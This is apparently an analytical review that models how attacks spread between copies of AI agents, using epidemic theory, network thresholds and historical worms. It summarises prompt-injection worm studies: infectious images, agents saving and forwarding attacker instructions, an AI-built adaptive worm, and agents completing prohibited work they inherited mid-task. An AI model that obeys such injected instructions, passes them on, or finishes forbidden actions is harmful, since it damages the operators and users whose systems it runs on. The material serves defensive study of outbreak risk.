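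In a timed example, an infected agent welcomes a new one to a group chat with a message that contains the attack. After 12 seconds, the new agent has read the message and begun to comply. It has saved the instructions after 25 seconds, carried out the attacker's command after 37 and confirmed this to the sender after 55. Another agent joins the chat 25 seconds later, and the newly infected agent takes a further 35 seconds to send it the same attack. The full cycle lasts 1 minute 55 seconds. In the first minutes of the Slammer worm's spread, an infected machine found about 13 new victims in the time this cycle takes.

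Much of the delay comes from running the model. A language model has to process a message before it can respond, and it then runs again for each word or part of a word it writes. An attack may also need more than one message. In the trials, the infected agent could make three attempts of up to eight conversation turns each, so a resistant target could take 24 turns.

A copy may also be idle for a while. *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulated workplaces and households where assistants wait for their users' requests, and even in the busiest of these, only 36–40% of the assistants acted in any one time step.

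An infected agent can pass on an attack without carrying out the attacker's command. In Zhang and colleagues' trials, agents using the model Kimi-K2.5 carried out the command 48% of the time but passed on the attack 55% of the time. An operator who watched only for other harmful actions would miss agents that spread the attack without doing anything else harmful.

A computer worm normally copies itself exactly, but an AI agent may reword what it passes on. Zhang and colleagues followed chains of up to five handovers. When agents wrote out the attack themselves, its wording became vaguer and less authoritative. In these chains, each handover succeeded 74% of the time, and the average length was 3.0 handovers. When agents passed on a reference to a fixed page or file, 86–96% of handovers succeeded and chains averaged more than four. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also found that agents summarised or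 dropped parts of the attack, so its main experiments relied on an outside server to restore the wording. With this server, the attack reached 60–80% of assistants in the larger simulations, in chains of up to eight handovers.

Copying errors don't necessarily stop an outbreak. At a 74% success rate per handover, a single chain has only about a 5% chance of surviving ten handovers. But if every infected agent contacts two others, it infects about 1.5 of them on average, so the number of cases grows even though most chains end. The success rate would have to fall below 50% to prevent this, which could happen if the attack's wording kept getting worse.

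### A worm that devises its own attacks

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that carries an AI agent, which studies each machine, looks for a weakness and devises an attack to suit it. The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with various operating systems and flaws. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4.

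The worm took about five days to reach half of the network. Slammer would have needed about 1.6 minutes to infect half of 75,000 vulnerable machines, according to the logistic formula. The new worm took more than 4,000 times as long on a network less than 1/2,000 the size. Guan and colleagues attribute its slower spread to the hundreds of model runs each target required.

Slammer spread exponentially at first, whereas the number of machines the new worm infected rose roughly in a straight line, then more slowly as only the difficult targets remained. All the new worm's copies shared one pool of processors, which may have limited their combined speed just as full internet connections limited Slammer. Exponential growth is also hard to see among only 33 machines.

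Five days could be too short an estimate for a real network, because every machine in the test network had at least one exploitable flaw, none ran security software, and any machine could contact any other. The worm also used shared processors, which was faster than initially running everything on a single captured machine. However, the worm used a fairly small model from 2025. Only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and most of the failures came from faulty attack code, so the worm would probably spread faster with a better model.

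The worm is slow, but it can spread between machines that don't share a flaw. It also gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three extra machines, whose flaws became public only after the model's training had ended. Fixing one flaw would have stopped Slammer completely, but this worm could try another. For a population of digital minds, running the copies on different kinds of machine might therefore delay such an attacker without stopping it.

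### Why copies are similarly susceptible

Copies of one model process a message with the same weights, so wording that works on one copy will probably work on many others. It won't work every time, because the copies have different instructions and histories, and their output is usually partly random.

*Agent Smith* tested how much the copies' individual histories matter. The researchers designed an infectious image using conversations among 64 simulated agents, then released it among 256 new agents with different roles and pictures in their memories. All the agents used the same model. After about 15 rounds of conversation, the image had made 90% of the new agents produce the attacker's text. When the researchers encouraged the agents to play their roles more fully, which made their conversations more varied, reaching 90% took only a round or two longer.

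Differences between models matter much more. The table shows how often Zhang and colleagues' attack succeeded, meaning that the agent saved the instructions, carried out the command and passed on the attack.

| Model | Success on the first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
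| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

Copies of the same model can share its strengths as well as its weaknesses. If every copy used Minimax-M2.5, almost all of them would be easy targets for the attack, while a population based on Kimi-K2.5 would be more resistant throughout.

The gains from repeated attempts also suggest that copies don't respond purely at random. If each attempt on a GLM-5 agent had an independent 48% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 86% of the time. The actual figure was 56%, so an agent that resisted once was likely to resist again. This is partly because the averages combine easy and difficult versions of the attack, whose success rates against GLM-5 ranged from 16% to 92%.

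Using several models does not necessarily protect a population. In one *Agent Smith* experiment, half the agents used one model and half used another. The researchers designed the image to work on both, and it infected almost all the agents. If it had worked on only one model, half of all contacts would have been with agents it could not infect, and R0 would have been half as large. Mixing models therefore protects best against an attacker who does not know about the mixture or cannot find an attack that works on every model in it.

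*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) estimates how resistant a shared model would have to be to stop an attack from spreading. It calculates R0 by multiplying the number of agents that an infected agent contacts by the chance of infecting each one. The most resistant model in the tests it cites, Claude Opus 4.6, gave in to 10.7% of attacks. At that rate, R0 exceeds 1 when an infected agent contacts ten others. With 20 contacts, a single infected agent has an 85% chance of starting an outbreak.

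With exactly ten contacts, the same calculation gives an attack only about a 14% chance of spreading widely, because most outbreaks that start from one case die out early by chance. A forum that everyone reads is far more dangerous. Even at a success rate of 10.7%, one infected post in a forum with 1,000 members would infect 107 of them on average.

The calculation assumes that each agent responds to an attack independently of the others. Copies of the same model probably violate this assumption. An attack that fails on the first few copies will often fail on the rest, and one that succeeds on them may succeed on almost all the others. Outbreaks among copies would then vary more in size than the calculation predicts, even if the average success rate were the same.

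### Continuing another agent's unsafe work

A copy may also adopt unsafe behaviour without an elaborate attack, simply because another agent has already begun it. Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent tested this in 20 simulated workplace tasks, ranging from software releases to medical communication.

The researchers ran each task in three versions. In the first, the agent had a legitimate assignment. In the second, it received a direct request to do something prohibited. In the third, its records showed the same prohibited work already in progress, with only the final action left, and its only new instruction was to continue. The researchers counted harm only when the agent carried out the prohibited action.

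Harm rates were 0–5% in the normal version and 40–95% with inherited work. The rates with inherited work were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than after the direct request. The agents were therefore more likely to finish a prohibited job than to start the same job when asked. This could matter for copies that often hand unfinished work to each other, since a copy that would refuse a harmful request may still finish the job if it arrives half done.

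The low figure for normal tasks is quite uncertain. Each configuration ran each task once, so 5% is a single harmful result in 20 tasks. Even if the true rate were 10%, there would be about a one in eight chance of seeing none.

Even a much lower rate could start an outbreak in a large population. If p is the chance that a copy begins unsafe work during a task, the chance of at least one case in M independent tasks is

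1 − (1 − p)^M

If p is one in a million and there are a million tasks a day, the chance of at least one case on a given day is 63%. This calculation is correct only if copies fail independently, and identical copies might not. An unusual instruction sent to thousands of them could cause many to fail at once, giving an outbreak many starting points.

The experiment did not produce a self-sustaining outbreak, because the researchers themselves wrote the unsafe work into the agents' records, using a model with weakened safeguards. If every recipient that carried out the prohibited action also handed the work on, an R0 above 1 would require between 1.1 and 2.5 handovers per infected agent. Nobody has measured how often agents would hand the work on.

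Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that more than 50 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from each other were in contact within hours of the first message on 8 July 2026, and that about 1,200 had taken part by 13 July. The number grew partly because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July.

### From rounds to minutes or days

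*Agent Smith* (2024) still has the largest simulation of an attack spreading between agents, with about a million agents. The simulation used LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023, so it is weak evidence of how easily an attacker could infect current models. It remains useful for showing how quickly an attack can spread once it works.

The agents talk in random pairs, and only the one asking the question can infect its partner. If c is the share of agents carrying the infection, its average change per round is

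qc(1 − c)/2 − γc

where q is the chance that an infected questioner infects an uninfected partner, and γ is the chance that a carrier recovers in that round. The 2 appears because only half of the agents ask questions. If q is at most 2γ, the infection dies out. Otherwise it settles at a share of 1 − 2γ/q. With q at 0.9 and γ at 0.1, for example, about 78% of agents end up infected.

Agents recovered when newer pictures pushed the infectious one out of their memory, but not fast enough to end the infection. With room for ten pictures, it took 17 or 18 rounds for 90% of 256 agents to be producing the attacker's text at the same time. Reducing the memory to two pictures increased this to about 23 rounds.

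In the million-agent simulation, almost all the agents were infected after 27 to 31 rounds. The researchers started this run with the image in the memories of 1,024 agents to reduce computation, although the paper's summary describes an attack that starts with one agent. With perfect transmission and no recovery, the number of carriers grows by half in each early round, so going from one carrier to 1,024 would take about 17 rounds. An outbreak that began with a single agent would therefore have taken roughly 44 to 48 rounds, or longer if some early transmissions failed.

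Going from a million agents to a billion would add about 17 rounds to the attack's spread. *Agent Smith* gives 14 because its formula treats growth as continuous instead of happening once per round.

A round has no fixed length, so how long an attack takes to spread depends on how often agents talk. They might talk without a break, with each round taking two minutes, about as long as the full cycle in Zhang and colleagues' example. Or each agent might have one conversation an hour because it spends the rest of its time on other work.

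| | Two minutes per round | One hour per round |
|---|---|---|
| Early doubling time | 3.4 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| 27–31 rounds, from 1,024 infected agents | 54–62 minutes | 27–31 hours |
| 44–48 rounds, from one infected agent (estimate) | 88–96 minutes | 44–48 hours |

If the agents communicate at the faster assumed rate, the infection doubles more quickly than Code Red did but takes over 30 times as long to double as Slammer did. At the slower rate, it takes almost two days to spread from one agent to a million, which might give people time to respond if they noticed it early. Both columns use the same model and attack, so the difference comes entirely from how often the agents communicate.

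### AgentWorm's reproduction numbers

Zhang and colleagues used their measured success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 agents. They assumed that in each cycle of interaction, every infected agent contacts five others and has a 5% chance of recovering, after which it can be infected again. The projection gave an R0 of between 21 and 32, depending on the model, higher than the usual figures for measles.

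Their formula is

R0 = ln(1 + ks)/[−ln(1 − g)]

where k is the number of contacts per cycle, s is the chance of infecting each contact, and g is the chance of recovery per cycle. The infection eventually settles at a share of 1 − 1/R0. They also considered a population where operators clean up half of all infected agents in every cycle, and the formula gives much lower values of R0 for that scenario.

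| Model | s | R0 at 5% recovery | Share infected | R0 at 50% recovery | Share infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 21.4 | 95% | 1.6 | 37% |
| GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super | 56% | 26.0 | 96% | 1.9 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 31.0 | 97% | 2.3 | 56% |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 84% | 32.1 | 97% | 2.4 | 58% |

Raising the recovery rate from 5% to 50% cuts R0 by a factor of more than 13 but has a much smaller effect on speed. The number of infected agents initially doubles every 0.4 to 0.7 cycles at 5% recovery and every 0.7 to 1.7 cycles at 50%. Cleaning up half of the infected agents each cycle would therefore protect many agents in the long run but would not delay the early spread much.

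These values of R0 also depend on how the calculation treats a cycle. The formula converts new infections per cycle into a continuous rate, which is lower because it assumes that new victims start infecting others before the cycle ends. A simpler method multiplies the infections an agent causes per cycle by the average number of cycles it stays infected. At 50% recovery, an agent stays infected for two cycles on average and infects 2 to 4.2 others in each, so R0 is between 4 and 8.4.

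The choice can determine whether there is an outbreak. With one contact per cycle, an average success rate of 63% and 50% recovery, the formula gives an R0 of 0.7 and the infection disappears, while the simpler count gives about 1.3 and the infection persists. Agents that mostly respond one at a time could fit either description, depending on how soon a newly infected agent gets its next turn.

Zhang and colleagues expect a real attack to spread more slowly than in their tests. Other messages would compete for an agent's attention, people might notice suspicious requests, and some owners would have changed the default settings. The researchers also had no data on how many contacts agents have or how often owners repair their agents, so they assumed five contacts and 5% recovery.

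The biggest uncertainty is whom the agents contact. The projection assumes uniform mixing, so it cannot show whether groups or weak links would slow the attack. At 5% recovery, an agent stays infected for 20 cycles on average and makes 100 contacts in that time. An R0 above 20 is possible only if most of these contacts are with different agents. If an agent always talked to the same five agents, one of which had infected it, it could infect at most the other four, however long it stayed infected.

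Personal assistants that serve particular households or offices probably talk to many of the same agents repeatedly. Copies that pick partners at random from a shared directory would fit the projection's assumption much better.

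## How the pattern of connections changes the spread

An attack that passes between copies can travel only along the links between them. It could therefore spread very differently through two populations that run identical software and send the same number of messages, if their copies are linked differently.

Five simple layouts cover most of the possibilities. In a grid, each copy links only to its four nearest neighbours. A grid with shortcuts adds a few links between distant copies. In a network with hubs, most copies have few links and a few have very many. In a star, one central copy links to all the others, which have no other links. In a fully connected network, every copy links to every other.

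### A few shortcuts across a grid

If a million copies form a square grid whose opposite edges join, and each infected copy infects all its neighbours in one step, the infection takes 776 steps to reach 90% of the copies. New cases appear only along the edge of the infected area, as with a crop disease.

Adding 500 links between randomly chosen copies to the grid's two million lets the infection reach 90% of copies in roughly 140 steps. Each of these shortcuts starts a new infected area far from the first, which grows until its edge meets more shortcuts. As a result, early cases double about every 11 steps.

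A few long-range links can greatly shorten the paths across a network, an effect that Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz made famous in 1998 with a model that starts as a ring. *The New Science of Networks* (2004) illustrates it with 1,000 nodes that have ten links each on average. When all the links are local, two randomly chosen nodes are about 50 steps apart. Moving about 1% of the links to random destinations cuts this to roughly ten steps, although nearly every node still has the same neighbours. Keeping copies in local groups can slow an attack, but an operator could lose much of that delay if a handful of copies also worked for distant groups. Air routes similarly shorten the path between distant places, which is why effective distance predicts a disease's arrival better than geographic distance does.

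### The threshold 1/λ1

The network also affects whether an infection can persist. Let b be the rate at which an infected copy infects a given neighbour, and γ the recovery rate. Let λ1 be the largest eigenvalue of the contact matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair of copies that share a link and a 0 for every other pair. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) gives the standard condition that the infection dies out if b/γ is below 1/λ1, and can persist and spread if b/γ is above it.

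For a small network, λ1 is easy to find by hand. Give each copy a positive number, then replace each number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. If every number is multiplied by the same factor, that factor is λ1. In a ring of five copies, start with 1 everywhere. Each copy has two neighbours, so every number becomes 2 and λ1 is 2. If five fully connected copies also start with 1, every number becomes 4 and λ1 is 4. In a star with four outer copies, give the centre 2 and the others 1. The centre becomes 4 and the others become 2, so λ1 is again 2.

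The threshold for b/γ is therefore 0.5 for the ring and the star, and 0.25 for the fully connected network. If an infection lasts an hour on average, an infected copy in the ring has to infect each neighbour at a rate above 0.5 per hour to exceed the threshold. If all five copies are connected to each other, a rate above 0.25 per hour is enough.

The differences are much larger for a million copies. The second column of the table again assumes that every contact succeeds.

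| Layout | Steps to reach 90% | λ1 | Threshold for b/γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 776 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Grid with 500 shortcuts | about 140 | between 4 and 5 | 0.20–0.25 |
| Hubs, the largest with 3,000 links | typically fewer than 10 | at least 55 | at most 0.018 |
| Star | 1 or 2 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Fully connected | 1 | 999,999 | 0.000001 |

Shortcuts change the speed far more than the threshold. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) points out that λ1 can't exceed the largest number of links any node has. If no copy has more than one shortcut, that number is 5, so the threshold stays close to the grid's 0.25 even though the infection spreads more than five times as fast.

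The same condition applies to many kinds of infection. In *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010) showed that the threshold depends on the network only through λ1, whether recovered hosts gain lasting immunity, temporary immunity or none. Their formula also covers hosts that gain temporary protection before they are infected. If copies spend half their time protected this way, the threshold doubles.

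But passing the threshold doesn't guarantee a large outbreak. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié use the ring as a counterexample in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*. Suppose each infected copy has one chance to infect each neighbour, succeeds 90% of the time, and then becomes immune. With λ1 at 2, this is well above the threshold, yet the infection reaches only 19 copies on average, however large the ring is, because a single failure on each side ends it.

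### Why hubs lower the threshold

A hub catches an infection easily because it has many neighbours, and then passes it to many others. In a star with 10,000 outer copies and b/γ at 0.02, an infected centre infects about 200 of them before it recovers. Each has only about a 2% chance of reinfecting the centre, but together they do so about four times on average, which keeps the infection going. If b/γ is 0.005, the centre infects about 50 outer copies, which reinfect it only about 0.25 times on average, so the infection soon dies out. Because the infection has to travel out and back, the threshold for b/γ is 1 divided by the square root of the number of outer copies.

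If recovery brings immunity, the centre can't catch the infection twice, and the size of an outbreak depends heavily on where it starts. Take a star of the same size in which each contact has a 0.5% chance of passing on the infection. By Draief and colleagues' formulas, an outbreak that starts at the centre infects 51 copies on average, including the first, while one that starts at an outer copy infects about 1.3 because it usually fails to reach the centre.

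Some networks have many hubs of different sizes. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001) studied networks in which the share of nodes with k links falls roughly as k⁻³. Nodes with very many links are rare in these networks, but far more common than in a random network with the same average number of links per node.

A randomly chosen link is more likely to lead to a hub than to an ordinary node because hubs have more links. In Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's equations, the infection can therefore grow if b/γ exceeds the average number of links divided by the average squared number of links. Suppose that 9,900 copies have four links each and 100 have 200 each. The average number of links is about 6 and the average squared number is about 416, so the threshold is about 0.014. It would be about 0.17 if every copy had the average number of links.

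As a scale-free network grows, so does its largest hub, and the average squared number of links per node grows without limit, so the threshold approaches zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found no threshold in simulations with up to 8.5 million nodes. In a finite network, though, the size of the largest hub keeps the threshold above zero, and an operator could raise the threshold by limiting the number of links per copy. The effect also depends on how common hubs are. If the share of nodes with k links falls faster than k to the power −4, epidemics behave as they would in a uniform network, according to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*.

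Even without a threshold, a weak infection persists in very few nodes. In the simulated networks, which average six links per node, the infected share is roughly 2e^(−γ/(3b)), or about 7% when b/γ is 0.1 and about 0.3% when it is 0.05. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used this result to explain why computer viruses in the late 1990s lingered at low levels for months, even though antivirus updates usually appeared within days or weeks. They also wrote that nobody had seen a virus grow exponentially in the wild, but Code Red did so soon afterward.

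Prakash and colleagues recommend immunising the nodes whose removal lowers λ1 the most. They warn that protecting hubs instead can miss nodes with few links that join otherwise separate groups. Finding the nodes to immunise should be easier among copies of a digital mind than among people, because an operator could record which copies exchange messages.

### What small groups of AI agents show

The table makes full connection look extremely dangerous because it assumes that each extra link adds contact, which is unrealistic for a copy that can send only so many messages an hour. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, showed that if each infected sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its contacts, the threshold doesn't depend on the number of links. A copy that sends 12 messages an hour causes the same number of early infections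 whether it has 20 contacts or 20,000, provided that most of them are still uninfected.

In their simulations of 32 agents, the chance of an outbreak rose from 27% with 16 links per agent to 58% with 30 when each link carried a fixed amount of communication and two-thirds of exposures led an agent to adopt the error. When each sender instead had a fixed total amount of communication across its links, the chance stayed between 16% and 28%, and the threshold did not change.

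Niu and colleagues also tested six agents running grok-4.3. They planted one false answer in each task and gave every agent two, four or five links. On average, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbours accepted the false answer, respectively, which was one-third of those exposed in each case. The researchers had in effect set this share, because they told each agent how reliable its own evidence was, and only two of the six reliability levels were low enough for it to trust the false report instead. The agents followed this rule in all 420 decisions, so the experiment measures the effect of more exposures rather than how gullible the model is.

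In the 12 tasks that the researchers followed to the end, the false answer reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two links, and 33% when each had four or five. About a third of the agents were vulnerable, so four links each were already enough to reach all the vulnerable ones.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed a single false claim through agents in several layouts. By the end, it had reached about 100% of agents in a star, 98% in a decentralised network and 92% in a layered one. In the models fitted to these results, agents abandoned the claim at a rate of at most 2.5% per round. When recovery is this rare, b/γ is far above the threshold in almost any network where messages can travel in a loop. The layout then mostly affects how quickly an error spreads and has little effect on whether it spreads.

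In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) reports a sharper contrast between layouts, but with only three agents. Each agent preferred certain styles of reasoning and judged other agents' answers. When a preference passed along a chain, only about 1.3% of it remained after three steps, by Liu's measure. When all three agents judged one another, each agent's preferences became more concentrated, which Liu calls a cascade.

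The evidence for that cascade is weak. The variety of the agents' strategies fell by only 0.9–1.6%. When Liu replaced the judges with coin flips, the measured influence between agents was about as strong as in some of the real trials. A chain of coin-flipping judges would also seem to suppress preferences, since multiplying three such values gives less than 1%. Liu counts a spread as a cascade if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1, but the matrix gives each agent an influence of 1 on itself, so even slight mutual influence raises the eigenvalue above 1.

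### One source for every copy

In the stars described so far, infection can travel both to and from the centre, but a template or an update service usually sends data only from the centre to the copies. If the copies can't alter the source, the contact matrix has no loops, so λ1 is zero and the threshold is infinite. No chain of infection can then sustain itself, but a corrupted source can still reach every copy in one step, which an operator who checked only the threshold would miss.

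The largest recent measurement of such a channel comes from an accident on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The file made the software look for a value that did not exist, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows computers.

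CrowdStrike's faulty update hit an average of about 109,000 computers a minute for 78 minutes. At that rate, Code Red would have infected its 359,000 victims in just over three minutes. No computer infected another, so the speed depended only on how often machines fetched updates and how quickly the company's servers could supply them. Computers that were offline during the 78 minutes were not affected. CrowdStrike had not released this type of file in stages. Doing so would have limited how many machines received it before anyone noticed the fault.

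Repairs took much longer. Many computers crashed before they could download a corrected file, so staff had to delete the faulty one by hand. CrowdStrike said about 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 25 July, six days after the accident. A channel that delivers harm within an hour may therefore be unable to deliver the remedy if the harmed copies can no longer read from it.

A shared source also changes how many copies a quick response can protect. Suppose two attacks each take 78 minutes to reach 90% of a million copies. One spreads from copy to copy, as in the logistic model, and the other comes from a corrupted source that the copies read at random moments. After 39 minutes, the contagious attack has reached about 0.3% of the copies and the corrupted source about 68%. A response that stopped the attack at that point would protect almost all the copies in the first case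 but only about a third in the second. The corrupted source is easier to notice, since it affects 1% of the copies within about 20 seconds, and easier to shut off, since there is only one.

### A worm that fed back into a shared source

Some attacks combine a shared source with contagion. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public registry where programmers download packages of JavaScript code. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for login details. If any let the programmer publish on npm, the worm used them to add itself to that person's other packages.

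The security company Socket reported about 40 infected packages on 15 September and nearly 500 a day or two later. These figures partly reflect how quickly researchers found the packages. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later put the total at more than 500. GitHub, which owns npm, removed the packages and blocked uploads that showed signs of the worm. Because the npm registry had distributed the infected packages, it was also the best place to stop the worm.

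A package infected by this worm could reach thousands of computers, but the worm could spread further only from those belonging to people who published packages. Suppose that each stolen account controls ten packages, that 1,000 computers install each package before its removal, and that one in 5,000 of those computers gives the worm another publishing account. Each stolen account then leads to two more on average, so the worm spreads even though 9,998 of the 10,000 installations infect nobody else.

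Among copies of a digital mind, how an attack spreads depends largely on who can write to the shared source. If only the developers can change the template, the connections form a one-way star. A shared memory or tool library that every copy can edit makes the star two-way, so an attack on one copy could reach all the others in two steps. Training a new template on the copies' conversations would also open a path back to the source, though probably a slow and unreliable one.

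### When one exposure is not enough

The models above describe simple contagion, in which a single exposure can be enough to infect, as a single packet was for Slammer. The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued in 2007 that many human behaviours spread by complex contagion, in which people adopt a behaviour only after seeing several others do so. This is especially likely when the behaviour is risky or demanding, or is useful only if others join in.

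Shortcuts help simple contagion but may not help complex contagion. Suppose a copy adopts a behaviour only after two of its neighbours have. A single long link gives a distant copy only one exposure, which isn't enough. Local links work better than long ones if linked copies have neighbours in common. On a grid where copies also have diagonal links, a copy just outside a straight edge of the affected area touches three affected copies, so the behaviour can advance. With only four links per copy, it touches one, so the edge stops moving.

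Nobody knows which kind of contagion best describes attacks on AI agents. Xie and colleagues' model assumes that one successful exposure is enough, and one false report convinced the vulnerable agents in Niu and colleagues' experiment. An operator could try to make contagion complex by requiring two other copies to agree before a copy acts on an unusual request. This would probably protect copies of one template less than different people, since copies tend to fall for the same messages.

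### Conventions among up to 100,000 agents

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied a process closer to complex contagion in populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. The agents played a naming game in which two agents met, each chose one of two words, and both succeeded if the words matched. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings, and nobody told the agents to agree as a group.

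For each choice, the researchers used the probabilities with which four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) had chosen each word given each possible memory, rather than running a language model every time. They tested 11 pairs of words in a fully connected population, in a network with hubs, in a nearly uniform network, and in a random network where every agent had four links.

For every model except Llama, agents agreed fastest in the fully connected population and slowest with four links each. With four links, QwQ agents took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long as when fully connected, depending on the word pair. With 16 links, they took at most 1.8 times as long for any pair. With 256 links, they took at most 1.05 times as long, although each agent could meet only about 2.6% of the population of 10,000.

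Fixed neighbours caused part of the delay, because small groups settled on a different word from the rest of the population. When the researchers reshuffled the links before every meeting, agreement usually came faster, and by 45% in the ten slowest cases. Local agreement could also help. With one pair of words, Llama agents never reached agreement when fully connected but always did with four fixed links each. This benefit disappeared when the links kept changing.

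The network affected which word won in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement. For example, GPT-4o agents nearly always settled on "she" over "he" when fully connected, but usually on "he" when each had four links.

Passaro and colleagues then tested how easily a minority could overturn an established word. They replaced some of the 10,000 agents with committed ones that always used the other word, and looked for the smallest share that succeeded in at least half of the trials. The table gives the median share for randomly placed committed agents. The preferred word is the one a fully connected population tends to choose.

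| Model | Word to overturn | Fully connected | Network with hubs | Four links each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | preferred | 16.6% | 15.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | other | 10.2% | 9.0% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | preferred | 28.8% | 21.1% | 12.8% |
| Phi-4 | other | 26.2% | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | preferred | 43.5% | 37.1% | 42.2% |
| QwQ-32B | other | 23.0% | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | preferred | 23.7% | 25.6% | 30.7% |
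| Llama 3.1 70B | other | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Sparse links slowed agreement for most models but often made it easier to overturn. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, fewer links made both words easier to overturn. For QwQ, this was clearly true only of the word it did not prefer. Llama's preferred word became harder to overturn, and the network had no significant effect on its other word.

Chance clusters of committed agents may explain this. In a fully connected population where 13% of agents are committed, every ordinary agent meets a committed one about 13% of the time. If each agent instead has four fixed links, about 8% of ordinary agents have at least two committed neighbours and so hear the new word in at least half of their meetings. These agents may switch first and then help convert others.

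Placement mattered even more. In the network with hubs, a median of 2.6% of agents was enough when they occupied the hubs, compared with 16% at random positions and 35% at the positions with the fewest links. In all three cases, the minority held about 16–18% of all link ends. If every link is equally busy, a minority needs a certain share of the conversations rather than of the agents, and a few hubs can provide it.

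The twelvefold delay in the naming game does not measure how much sparse links would slow an attack, because words spread differently from infections. The agents start with empty memories and influence one another in both directions, whereas an outbreak starts from one infected host. An agent that hears a new word once can easily return to the old one. A single infected host can start an epidemic, but a committed minority usually fails unless it is large enough. Committed agents also never make others committed.

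The experiment is more relevant to habits that copies might develop together, such as which requests they treat as normal. Someone could change such a habit by adding or controlling enough participants in well-connected positions, without breaking into any copy. Limiting each copy to a few fixed partners would slow many contagious messages, but might make this kind of influence easier.

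## Physical limits on attacks between digital minds

Some limits on an attack's speed would remain even if every copy could contact every other, all of them shared a flaw, and nobody had designed anything to slow the attack. A signal takes time to travel between copies, the network takes time to transmit the data, and in some attacks the victim has to read and think before it can infect others.

### Signal delay

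Light travels through optical fibre at roughly 203,000 km per second (Brodsky, *It's Time to Learn About Latency*, 2025). The far side of the Earth is about 20,000 km away, so a signal takes about 100 milliseconds to get there. Most real connections are slower because of indirect cable routes, congestion and busy equipment. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) compared measured round trips in the United States with the time light needs to travel the length of each cable route. Only 11% of the routes came within 25% of that limit.

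Such short delays barely slow most worms. Suppose that an infected host causes β infections per unit of time and that each takes a time τ to arrive. The infections arriving now set out when the number of infected hosts was smaller by a factor of e^(−rτ), so the growth rate r satisfies

r = βe^(−rτ)

For Slammer, with seven victims a minute and a delay of 0.1 seconds, r is only about 1% lower than β. The delay matters more when an infected host can cause about one infection per delay, or ten a second here, which makes r 57% of β. If every one of Slammer's 4,000 guesses a second had found a new victim, r would have been about 45 per second instead of 4,000. Infecting 90% of a million hosts would then have taken roughly 0.4 seconds, close to the half second in the flash worm simulation.

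Over longer distances, the effect of the delay depends on how fast the outbreak grows. The table uses assumed doubling times of 6 seconds for Slammer and 25 minutes for Code Red.

| Destination | One-way delay | Doublings in that time at Slammer's rate | Doublings at Code Red's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far side of the Earth | 0.1 seconds | 0.02 | less than 0.001 |
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 0.2 | less than 0.001 |
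| Mars | 3–22 minutes | 30–220 | 0.1–0.9 |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 22 million | 89,000 |

At the Slammer worm's rate, an outbreak would infect 90% of a million copies on Earth in 2.3 minutes, before any signal could reach Mars. The two planets would have separate outbreaks, one after the other. At the Code Red worm's rate, a signal would reach Mars in less time than the outbreak takes to double, so copies on both planets would behave almost like a single population. Even a slow worm would finish spreading in one place before reaching the other, but only if the two were separated by interstellar distances.

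A long delay gives the distant population little advantage, though, because a warning travels no faster than the attack. If an infectious message leaves for Mars immediately and people on Earth take an hour to notice the outbreak, their warning arrives an hour after the message, whether Mars is three light minutes away or 22. A fix that took a week to write would reach the nearest star a week after the attack, even though both had travelled for more than four years.

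Sparse traffic helps defenders more. If only one infectious message in 1,000 goes to Mars, the attack will typically have infected about 1,000 copies on Earth before the first such message leaves. This takes ten doublings, or one minute at Slammer's rate and about four hours at Code Red's. An alarm sent within that time would reach Mars before the attack does.

Distance also slows attacks that depend on replies. An attacker who had to send a machine 100 queries, waiting for each reply before sending the next, would wait about 20 seconds in total if the target were on the far side of the Earth. If it were on Mars, the wait would be between 10 and 73 hours. But this would delay only the first infection there, since the infected machine could then attack its neighbours.

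### How much data has to travel

A connection of 10 gigabits per second can send Slammer's 404-byte packet in about 0.3 microseconds. A one-terabyte template, large enough for a trillion weights of one byte each, takes just over 13 minutes on the same connection. Distance therefore accounts for nearly all of the packet's delay between opposite sides of the Earth, but almost none of the template's.

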